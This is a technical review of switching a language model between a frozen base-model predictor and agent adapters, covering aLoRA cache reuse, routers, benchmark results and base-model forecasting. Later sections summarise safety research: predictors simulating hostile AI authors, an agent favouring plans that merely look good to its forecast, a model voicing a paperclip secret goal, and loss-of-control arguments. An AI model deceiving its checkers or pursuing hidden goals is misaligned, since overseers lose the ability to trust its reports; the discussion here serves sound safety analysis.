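Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, designed an adapter that also takes effect partway through a text. Activated LoRA, or aLoRA, changes the weights only from a short invocation sequence onwards. In most of their specialised adapters the sequence is three or four tokens long and names the task. The keys become

kᵢ = xᵢW for tokens before the invocation

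kᵢ = xᵢ(W + Δ) for tokens after it starts

and the queries and values follow the same rule.

The frozen model's cache stays valid, which can be proved layer by layer. In the first layer, the tokens before the invocation have the same activations and are processed with the same weights whether or not an adapter comes later, so their keys, values and outputs are identical. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer.

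Suppose the frozen model has already processed 50,000 tokens, and the switch adds 50 more, including the invocation. Before aLoRA can produce its first token, attention has to compare the 50 new tokens with the 50,000 in the cache, which takes about 50 × 50,000 = 2.5 million operations. An ordinary LoRA adapter has to process the whole context again, which takes about 50,050², or 2.5 billion. These counts leave out constant factors such as the number of layers. The rest of the network also does about 1,000 times less work with aLoRA, because it processes 50 tokens instead of 50,050. The additional cache shrinks by the same factor, from 6.6 GB to 6.6 MB for Llama 3.1 8B.

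In return, the adapter has less influence over the context. LoRA can change the keys and values of earlier tokens so that information useful for its task is easier to find. With aLoRA those keys and values are fixed, so the adapter has to learn queries that find the information in them. Greenewald and colleagues think this is why aLoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than LoRA, although they never used a rank above 32.

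The paper compared LoRA and aLoRA adapters on seven randomly chosen tasks with four instruct models. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in LoRA's favour. A statistical test found no significant difference, but results varied so widely that it could easily have missed a modest one. With Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA scored 86 per cent at altering Hindi sentences and aLoRA scored 35. On writing questions about social situations, LoRA scored 52 per cent and aLoRA 89. The paper attributes this variation mainly to small datasets, but both tests had about 650 examples, so unstable training seems a likelier cause.

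The results were closer on tasks designed for this kind of adapter. In one, the adapter rates the frozen model's confidence in its own answer on a scale from 0 to 9. LoRA's average error was 0.50 and aLoRA's was 0.49. In another, the adapter detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. LoRA was 94.3 per cent accurate and aLoRA was 92.5 per cent accurate. Most of these tasks need only a word or a digit of output. Greenewald and colleagues did not train an adapter with reinforcement learning or test one that acts over many steps, so it is unclear whether aLoRA can support agent behaviour as well as LoRA can.

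### Returning to prediction mode

In a switch between predictor and agent, the frozen model would be a base model and the aLoRA adapter would supply the agent behaviour. Turning the agent on then takes little compute. Turning it off takes more, because the adapted weights produced the keys and values for everything the agent has written and every tool result it has read since the invocation. The base model must process all of that text itself before it can give exact predictions about what follows.

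Greenewald and colleagues call this a fairly minor concern, because their adapters write short outputs and a model processes existing text much faster per token than it generates new text. But an agent's transcript can be far longer. If the agent in the example adds 10,000 tokens, the base model needs about 10,000 × 60,000 = 600 million operations to process them, 240 times as many as turning the agent on required.

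Later forecasts take less computation if software keeps the base model's new cache. After another 1,000 tokens, the base model has to process only those, which takes about 61 million operations. But the agent needs its own cache for the same text, so every token after the invocation takes up memory twice. For the first 10,000 tokens, this adds 1.3 GB in Llama 3.1 8B. Software should also remove the invocation sequence from the text that the base model reads, because it is not part of the document.

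Reversing the roles would suit an agent that needs many short forecasts. Developers could freeze the agent and train a reverse adapter, activated by an invocation sequence, to restore prediction. The adapter could use the agent's cache to write a forecast and then be switched off, leaving the cache intact. However, the restored predictor would only be approximate, and it would have to work with keys and values that the agent's weights produced. Training on whole documents with the adapter on throughout, as Morris did, would not prepare it for that.

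### Measured speed-ups

Greenewald and colleagues first tested aLoRA adapters on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the prompt had 250 tokens, an aLoRA adapter was two to seven times faster than a LoRA adapter at finishing its step. With the longest prompts, it was more than 20 times faster on most models.

Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, tested larger models and examined how long each stage took. They modified vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. vLLM stores the cache in blocks and labels each block according to its tokens, the blocks before it and the adapter in use. Including the adapter in the label normally prevents different models from sharing blocks. Li, Greenewald and colleagues left it out of the labels for text before the invocation, so the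 frozen model and all its aLoRA adapters could share that part of the cache.

In the main test comparing aLoRA with LoRA, a model with 8, 70 or 123 billion parameters generated a 256-token answer to a prompt, then used an adapter to generate a 16-token evaluation of the answer. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the evaluation step was up to 58 times faster with aLoRA than with LoRA, and its first token appeared more than 100 times sooner. The adapters and prompts were random, which is reasonable for measuring speed but provides no evidence about quality.

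These figures cover only the adapter's step. The speedup for the whole task is smaller, because the 256-token answer takes as long to generate either way. Part of the speedup comes from shorter queues, since LoRA's long recomputation delays other requests on the same server. The advantage shrinks under heavy traffic, because the server runs out of cache and overwrites blocks it could have reused.

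Li, Greenewald and colleagues also measured a switch from adapters back to the frozen model. Five adapters evaluated an answer in parallel, and the frozen model then continued from the answer and the evaluations. The adapters had written only 80 tokens in total, so the frozen model had little new text to process. The extra processing needed to switch back after a long stretch of agent work has not been measured.

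### Rules, tools and routers

Software also needs a way to decide when to switch, and the simplest is a fixed rule. *RelayGen* (2026) has a large model do most of the reasoning and switches to a smaller model for some stretches when certain cues appear in the text. The smaller model also writes the final answer. A rule like this needs no training and is easy to check, but it works only if simple cues mark the right moments. Both models work on the user's task, so *RelayGen* switches between levels of ability within agent mode.

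Alternatively, the model can switch by calling a tool, as it would call a search engine. This lets it take the whole context into account. But the decision depends on the active weights, and an adapter that has damaged tool use may leave the model unable to switch back. Returning from prediction mode is harder still, because nothing in a base model's training reliably makes it call a tool once a forecast is complete. An agent could therefore use a tool to enter prediction mode, but a fixed rule should end that mode, for example when the predicted reply ends.

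A trained router learns the decision from examples or rewards. *A²FM* (2025), from OPPO's AI agent team, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to begin each response with a tag for one of three modes. In instant mode the model answers directly, in reasoning mode it works through the problem first, and in agentic mode it uses tools. The tag is in effect a control token that the model writes for itself. The model chooses a mode once per question and doesn't switch partway through.

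The model first imitated about 11,000 examples across the three modes. Where the right mode was unclear, the researchers used the one that had given the most accurate answers. They then used reinforcement learning on 6,000 questions, with twelve attempts at each. The researchers supplied the mode tag in nine attempts, three for each mode, and the model chose the mode in the other three. The forced attempts keep the model trying every mode, so it can discover when a neglected one works better.

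The reward also discourages unnecessary effort. If instant mode is usually enough for a question, a correct answer in either of the other modes earns 1 − p² instead of 1, where p is the success rate of the forced attempts. At p = 0.5 the reward is 0.75, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.19.

The router's choice matched the reference label for 92.2 per cent of questions in GAIA, a test of assistants with tools, 94.0 per cent in BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, and all 30 problems in AIME 2024. Always choosing agentic mode would have matched 84.5 per cent of the GAIA labels and every BrowseComp label, so the router did better than that simple rule on GAIA but worse on BrowseComp. Forcing agentic mode also raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.7 per cent on GAIA and from 13.4 to 14.4 per cent on BrowseComp. The router's main benefit was that it saved money. On general-knowledge questions, each correct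 answer cost 33.5 per cent less than in agentic mode and 45.2 per cent less than in reasoning mode.

A router could similarly learn when to enter prediction mode, as long as forecasts improved results on some of the training tasks. Training would probably have to force some forecasts, since an agent that never asks for a forecast can't learn whether one would help.

### When the model chooses its own adapter

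Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, tested repeated switching within a single task, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its thinking mode off. In each task, the model had to translate a data file into either JSON or Fauxjson, then write a program in either Python or Fauxthon to process the data. Fauxjson is JSON with its symbols swapped around, and Fauxthon is Python with its keywords and symbols swapped in the same way.

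Ge trained one rank-16 adapter on 20,000 Fauxjson translations, another on 20,000 Fauxthon programs, and a third, fused adapter on both sets. Each combination of formats had 50 tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the translated file was correct and the program worked on all ten inputs.

| Condition | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
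| No adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fused adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Model chooses | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

The fixed rule picked an adapter based on the extension of the file the model was about to write. In the setup where the model chose for itself, it was given one worked example and then called a tool to select one of the two adapters or neither. Claude Sonnet 5, a frontier model from Anthropic that Ge included for reference, solved 75 tasks.

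The fused adapter scored zero even though it had learned both formats better than the separate adapters. Outside the agent setting, it translated 44 of 50 files into Fauxjson, compared with 23 for the Fauxjson adapter, and passed 360 of 500 Fauxthon program tests, compared with 290 for the Fauxthon adapter. According to Ge, it failed as an agent because it had forgotten ordinary Python and JSON and wrote Fauxthon that was valid but did the wrong thing. It solved 3.7 per cent of HumanEval+, a set of ordinary programming problems. Training one adapter on everything can evidently damage abilities that a task needs between its specialised steps.

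The model's advantage over the fixed rule came entirely from the tasks that combined Fauxjson with Python. On those tasks, it wrote the Python program with the Fauxjson adapter still on, which the rule did not allow. This more than doubled the score, although the model solved none of the tasks when that adapter stayed on throughout.

The model solved only 4 of the 50 tasks that needed both adapters. If success at the two formats were independent, its scores of 37 and 30 would imply about 50 × 0.74 × 0.60 = 22, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The fixed rule solved 8, close to the 11 expected from its own scores, so switching itself seems to work and the model's choices are probably at fault. One possible explanation is that keeping the Fauxjson adapter on for the program works for Python but fails for Fauxthon. The difference between the model's 4 and the fixed rule's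 8 could easily be due to chance.

Ge also compared switching with subagents, which are separate copies of the model to which the main agent can assign parts of a task. The version with subagents solved 59 tasks, and its median failed attempt used 36,731 tokens, compared with 797 when the model switched its own adapters. A subagent starts with only the main agent's instructions, whereas a switched adapter continues from the full existing context. With Arrow, an existing method that routes each token separately, the model solved 43 tasks, fewer than with no adapter.

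All these results come from one model and one training seed, with a single attempt at each task. Ge chose artificial formats so that the skills would be easy to separate. Ge writes that existing software solves the cache problem, citing the work of Li, Greenewald and colleagues, but the paper does not report using it. That software reuses the cache only for adapters trained as activated LoRAs, and only for text before the adapter is invoked. An agent that moves repeatedly between two adapters would still have to reprocess its recent text after each switch.

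### Prescribed and free switching

WeAct, a web-research agent from Shi and colleagues, tests switching on realistic tasks. It has separate adapters for planning, search and writing on a frozen Qwen3-32B, with at most one active at a time. The agent uses one tool to load an adapter and another to release it. Each adapter was trained on examples that included the earlier work on the task and ended with the call that returns control.

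In the prescribed version, software loads the three adapters in order, switching when the active one returns control or uses up its budget. In the free version, the frozen model selects the next adapter and can go back to an earlier one. The table gives average accuracy over eight research benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| WeAct, prescribed switching | 45.47% |
| WeAct, free choice | 43.21% |
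| Full training of all weights | 42.80% |
| One adapter for all three skills | 38.73% |
| Best merge of the separate adapters | 35.66% |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 0.4-point gap between free choice and full training is negligible, and prescribed switching's 2.7-point lead over full training is only suggestive. Both switching methods lead the single adapter much more clearly, prescribed switching by 6.7 points and free choice by 4.5. The single adapter had as many parameters as the three separate ones combined, so its size does not explain these leads, but WeAct used about twice as much computation in training.

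Shi and colleagues also tested whether a shared adapter loses earlier skills as it is trained on new ones. They trained it on planning, search and writing one after another, in all six possible orders, and measured how often its top-ranked token matched the actual next token in held-out research transcripts. The table shows the results for a rank-96 adapter, in percentage points, with each skill's result averaged over the orders in which another skill came after it.

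| Skill | Gain from its own training | Lost after later training | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 14.31 | 1.82 | 12.7% |
| Search | 6.81 | 1.68 | 24.7% |
| Writing | 3.06 | 1.50 | 49.2% |

All three skills lost similar amounts in absolute terms, but writing lost nearly half its gain because it had gained the least to begin with. A rank-32 adapter lost 46.2 per cent of its writing gain, so tripling the capacity did not help. Three adapters that each received a random mixture of the skills lost 42.4 per cent. With one adapter per skill, the loss was zero by construction. The experiment used one seed. It measured predictions of an agent's text, so it is evidence about keeping skills apart, not about predicting documents.

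Separate adapters also preserved more of the model's general abilities than full training did. With external tools turned off, full training lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 58.0 to 46.4, while both versions of WeAct scored slightly above the original model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, both versions scored below the original model, but full training caused a much larger drop.

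WeAct uses ordinary LoRA, so it must rebuild the cache whenever the weights change. In 50 runs on web-navigation questions, managing the adapters and the cache took 8.2 per cent of the time when the agent could switch freely and 2.8 per cent when its switches were prescribed. These shares are small partly because the agent switches only a few times per task. It also keeps only the original question and the five latest tool results or user messages in full, replacing older ones with placeholders, so it has less text to reprocess. An agent that kept its full history and asked for a forecast before every action would spend much more of its time rebuilding the cache.

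The two studies have conflicting results on whether to let the model choose. In WeAct, the prescribed order did better on average, which makes sense when nearly every task involves planning, then searching, then writing. Free choice scored higher on GAIA (46.6 per cent to 40.8 per cent), where the tasks are more varied, but with only 103 questions this could be chance. In Ge's experiment, the model did better with free choice by finding a shortcut, but then did badly where the task needed both adapters.

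### A predictor that advises the agent

SLAaaT and WeAct both switch between skills, and one of the options is the frozen model with no adapter. In both papers this is a post-trained Qwen model, not a text predictor, although they call it the base model.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li et al.) suggests a combined system in which the agent could call the predictor for advice when it is unsure what will happen next.

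The closest experiment to this appears to be *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), which includes a real base model. Pretrained, fine-tuned and aligned versions of a model take turns writing segments of one response, and a small trained model chooses which version goes next. To train this switcher, the researchers had each version write the next segment, sampled several completions of the response from there, and recorded which version led to the best results on average. The switcher learned to predict that version from the question and the text so far.

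The base model in that system contributes part of the answer but does not forecast anything for the agent. An improvement could therefore come from the base model's more varied writing, or from knowledge that post-training had made harder to use. An improvement would not show that the base model's probabilities are useful to an agent. The versions are also separate checkpoints, so the system needs more memory than a single model with an adapter would.

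A direct test would use a base model with an agent adapter. At certain points, such as before the agent messages a customer, software would turn off the adapter and have the base model estimate the probabilities of several replies the customer might give. It would then add these estimates to the agent's context as text and turn the adapter back on. The test would compare this agent with one that gets no forecasts and one that makes its own with the adapter on. The last is needed because pausing to consider possible replies might help regardless of which model makes the forecast. All three should use the same amount of computation, including any used to rebuild the cache. If the agent did just as well with its own forecasts, there would be no need to switch weights in the middle of a task.

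## What the prediction mode is good for and where it fails

Post-training raises perplexity and often harms calibration, but a switch is only worth building if the base model is also better at something people need. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this without a switch, by comparing base models with assistants trained from them. Their results for base models still apply to an agent adapter on a frozen base model, because turning the adapter off gives exactly that base model. They may not apply to a predict token, which doesn't guarantee the base model's behaviour.

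### Varied samples and randomness

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were spread far more evenly. Measured by chi-squared, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. Raising the temperature of the 8B models did not fix the skew, apparently because much of the added randomness produced invalid answers.

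When asked for ten numbers in a row, three of the four post-trained 70B models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. However, sequences from all the post-trained models most often had no repeated numbers, which happens in only about one in 650 random sequences of this kind. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

A one-line program draws random numbers better than any language model, so West and Potts also tested games in which a player has to be unpredictable. The opponent could see the probability the model gave each possible move and played the best reply. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70B models won minus the percentage they lost.

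| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, imitation training only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, all post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best at rock paper scissors but still lost more rounds than it won. An agent that can call a random number generator would do better than any of these models without needing a prediction mode.

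No program can supply the variety in creative writing. West and Potts had people compare short poems by the base model and two of the assistants, all at 70B, in contests on four topics. A base-model poem won for originality in every contest, but none won for pleasantness and only one was the judges' favourite. The experiment was small, with five poems per model in each contest.

Variety also helps little if most of the samples are unusable. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models 22 tasks that have many correct answers, drew 100 responses to each, and used a program to count the different valid responses. The table shows averages for the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 model families.

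| Prompt | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models produced fewer than 20 valid responses in 100 when given only a description. They overtook the instruct models once they had examples to continue. Software that switches to prediction mode for varied samples should therefore rewrite the user's instruction as a document with a few examples, rather than pass it on unchanged.

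The last column shows that a model can learn to follow a description without losing its variety. Sorensen and colleagues collected varied data from more than 40 sources and trained the base models on all but a few sources, which they kept for testing. Each training text contained a description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a survey. They applied the ordinary next-token loss only to the outputs. An adapter post-trained for prediction in this way might provide a more useful prediction mode than the bare base model.

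### Predicting how people answer and act

Sorensen and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with target distributions, most of which came from human answers to survey questions and similar tasks. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It averaged 0.083 for base models, 0.228 for instruct models and 0.069 for spectrum-tuned models. The researchers report that instruct models did worse on every task, but in one of their 21 comparisons, Llama's instruct version was better at predicting draws from an urn. The base models also put only about half their probability on valid answers, which the averages don't reflect because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before comparing them.

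Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, seem to have found the opposite. They scored 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys and experiments. A score of 100 is a perfect match with the human answers, and 0 is no better than giving every answer the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning.

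Sorensen and colleagues read the probabilities of both base and instruct models directly, whereas Hu and colleagues did this only for base models. They asked instruct models to write down percentages, which were much more accurate than those models' token probabilities. An instruct model can therefore describe how a population would answer better than it can imitate that population, as the earlier study of sampling also found. An agent that only needs an estimate of public opinion may do better to write one than to switch modes.

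The benefit of post-training also depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions that most people answered the same way. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more varied and vanished at about 80 per cent of the maximum entropy, above which the base models did better.

Which kind of model predicts people better also depends on the length of the interaction. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, checking which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in games and lotteries. The table counts the comparisons in which each kind of model was better.

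| Decisions | Base better | Post-trained better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal occurred within single games. In bargaining, post-trained models predicted the first round better in 61 of 93 comparisons, but base models predicted later rounds better in 82 of 86. Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. That helps when people follow the textbook solution, as they roughly do in simple games, but not when they bluff or retaliate after several rounds. If post-training had only made the models forget things in general, they would not have got better at some predictions.

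A high correlation does not mean that the probabilities are accurate. A model that halved every correct probability would still have a perfect correlation. The people in the longer games were also playing against language models, although most did not know it.

These results give some support for using a base model to forecast a customer's next message late in a negotiation. Removing the agent's chat template would not make it predict as well, because the base models still won by five to one when both models received plain text. The base models also needed a carefully structured prompt. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompt with the opening of a data field for the decision. With simpler endings, the probability that the models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90 per cent to less than 10.

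A model trained specifically to predict users may be better still. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which instruct models playing users were too predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a model trained on the user's side of real conversations simulated users better than assistants prompted to play users. If an agent often needs to predict customers, an adapter trained on customers' messages could work better than no adapter.

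### Knowledge that the base model lacks

Turning off an agent adapter restores the base model exactly, which protects its predictions from the effects of agent training but also removes everything the adapter learned, including facts that would improve those predictions. For example, an agent might be trained on a booking system that did not exist when the base model was pretrained. The model might assign the system's actual reply a probability of 0.9 with the adapter on (a loss of 0.15 bits), but only 0.01 with it off (a loss of 6.6 bits).

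The base model may also mispredict what the agent can do. If the trained agent completes 80 per cent of refund requests, but similar attempts in the pretraining data succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the base model will tend to predict failure too often unless it is given evidence of the agent's record.

The simplest remedy is to add the missing facts to the context as text, for example from a manual or logs of earlier tasks. This works as long as the facts fit and someone knows which ones matter. Developers can also train the base model on new facts before adding the agent behaviour, as Fleshman and Van Durme did with news articles, but this changes the predictor, so they must measure its perplexity again. An environment model trained on the agent's own experience would be able to predict how the booking system behaves, but it might predict other text poorly.

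With a predict token, facts learned in agent mode may also be available in prediction mode, but so may unwanted agent behaviour.

### When a predictor predicts an agent

A model in prediction mode can still produce agent behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that base models learn to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Even a base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if its input is a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. In one early experiment, researchers did this by putting fourteen sample conversations in the prompt. The model was still predicting text, and a helpful reply was the most likely continuation.

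Turning off the adapter may not stop agent behaviour if the agent's transcript is still in the context. After 50,000 tokens of tool calls and results, the base model will probably predict another tool call, and if software runs that call, the system is still acting as an agent. Software should therefore not execute anything the model writes in prediction mode.

Recent base models have seen much more assistant-style text than older ones. Web pages now contain many conversations with assistants, and some developers add such text deliberately, as ByteDance did with one version of Seed-OSS-36B. A good predictor has to learn this text like any other. Someone who wants a predictor of human writing may therefore need a base model trained on older or filtered documents, because removing an adapter cannot remove what the base model learned in pretraining.

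Descriptions of AI systems, and not only transcripts, can influence how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this. In another case they describe, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a thought about its secret goal and continued it with making paperclips, a familiar goal in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that post-training had encouraged this goal. A base model asked to continue an AI's transcript might likewise draw on fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and leave open whether some of it comes from outside the simulated character.

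In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) see a greater danger in more capable predictors, which might predict the output of other AI systems without the user knowing. Suppose someone asks such a model to continue a research report dated ten years in the future. If AI systems are likely to write most research by then, the model may predict what an AI would write. If it also predicts that some of those systems will be hostile, the report could contain harmful advice, even though the predictor has no hostile aim. Hubinger and colleagues suggest wording the prompt to make a human author much more likely. Their argument is theoretical and depends on users being able to tell which author the model is predicting.

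### When an action is mistaken for evidence

A forecast can also go wrong because the agent itself chose the action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses two closed boxes to explain the problem, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A predictor is trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

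A predictor trained on records of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize learns to expect the prize with certainty, whichever box is opened. This is correct for the expert, but an agent that picks a box without knowing where the prize is will find it only half the time.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. The predictor computes

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

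because an expert's choice reveals where the prize is. For a choice that the agent makes blindly, the right calculation is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

The sums run over the two possible places for the prize. The notation do(a) means that the agent chose the action itself, without knowing what the expert knows. Its choice is therefore not evidence of where the prize is, and the probability of each place remains one half.

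Ortega and colleagues also simulated a less extreme case with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Before the first play, each machine has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. If an imitator picks one at random and treats its own choice as the expert's, it raises that machine's chance to 60 per cent before seeing the result. If the machine then pays nothing, the chance falls to 33 per cent, still higher than at the start. Counting only the result would have lowered it to 8 per cent. In the paper's sample runs of 20 plays, the imitator that treated its choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two out of three, while the one that learned only from results found the best machine every time.

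The same error could affect an agent that uses a base model to check its plans. Suppose the agent does not know which of two servers has failed and considers restarting the second. In the logs the base model was trained on, engineers usually restarted a server because they knew it was faulty. After the agent adds the restart command to the transcript, the base model may therefore predict that the fault will disappear. It would make the same prediction about restarting the first server, so its forecasts would not help the agent choose.

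According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, if the transcript contained a diagnostic report naming the faulty server, the command would add little information. Otherwise, software could follow the second formula. It would use the base model to estimate how likely each server is to be at fault before the command is added to the transcript, then to predict the command's result in each case, and average the predictions, weighted by those probabilities. This requires someone to know which hidden facts matter.

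Training can also correct the error, but recordings of experts are not enough. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act, then having an expert who knows the hidden facts reveal what they would have done in the same situation. An environment model can learn the right odds more simply if it is trained on an agent's own attempts, because choices made without knowing the hidden facts often fail in that data.

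### Likely text and true text

A text predictor estimates what a document will contain, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70 per cent of web pages on whether lightning can strike the same place twice give the wrong answer, "no". A perfect predictor of those pages gives "no" a probability of 0.7, and more training on them would not change that. Even so, base models are well calibrated on trivia questions, because the usual answer to a trivia question is normally the right one.

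Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place, an accurate prediction of the camera's image won't reveal the theft. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that determines which text ends up in the training data, from what people publish to how developers collect and filter it. Users can prompt the model only with a report that something happened, which doesn't establish that it did.

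A prompt can still make accurate text more likely, for example by stating that the next passage comes from a scientific journal, but only up to the accuracy of the documents that carry that label. Suppose 80 per cent of documents with the label come from journals, and that 95 per cent of those are accurate, compared with half of the others. The model should then assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 to the passage being accurate.

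The difference matters most when an agent uses predictions to choose between plans. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an agent choosing the action with the best predicted camera image might pick one that only makes things look good. With text, the agent might favour a plan that leads to a favourable report over one that solves the problem. Post-training can reward true answers when someone can check them, so agent mode may be better for a plain factual question.

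### A separate predictor or a reused base model

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue for building a separate system, called Scientist AI, that predicts without acting as an agent. They hope to keep many of the benefits of advanced AI while avoiding the risk that people lose control of it. One use they propose is research on even more capable AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. To keep the system from developing its own goals, they suggest using a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, or asking it only about hypothetical situations.

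Base models already meet part of this description, because pretraining scores each prediction against a fixed document, so a model cannot lower its loss by changing the world. But a base model can still predict agents or repeat common errors. A separate system is worth building only if it also solves these problems, perhaps by estimating whether claims are true instead of how often people make them. Pretraining a second large model would be expensive, and its proponents would need to show that it is more reliable and still useful.

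Hubinger and colleagues argue for using pretrained models because prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that really pursues it than one that pursues a more complicated goal. They consider careful prompting of these models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from them. They wrote this in January 2023, before developers trained models extensively as agents, but their argument is about the base model, so it still applies if the base weights stay frozen. A developer who trains an agent from a base model already has the predictor.

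Reusing the base model is the obvious choice for drafting varied text or simulating survey answers. Using it to check an agent's plans is harder, because the agent could influence the forecast through what it writes in the context, even if the base weights have not changed. Separate software should therefore decide when the base model runs and what text it receives. A predict token is less suitable for checking plans, because training the agent also changes the predictor's weights.
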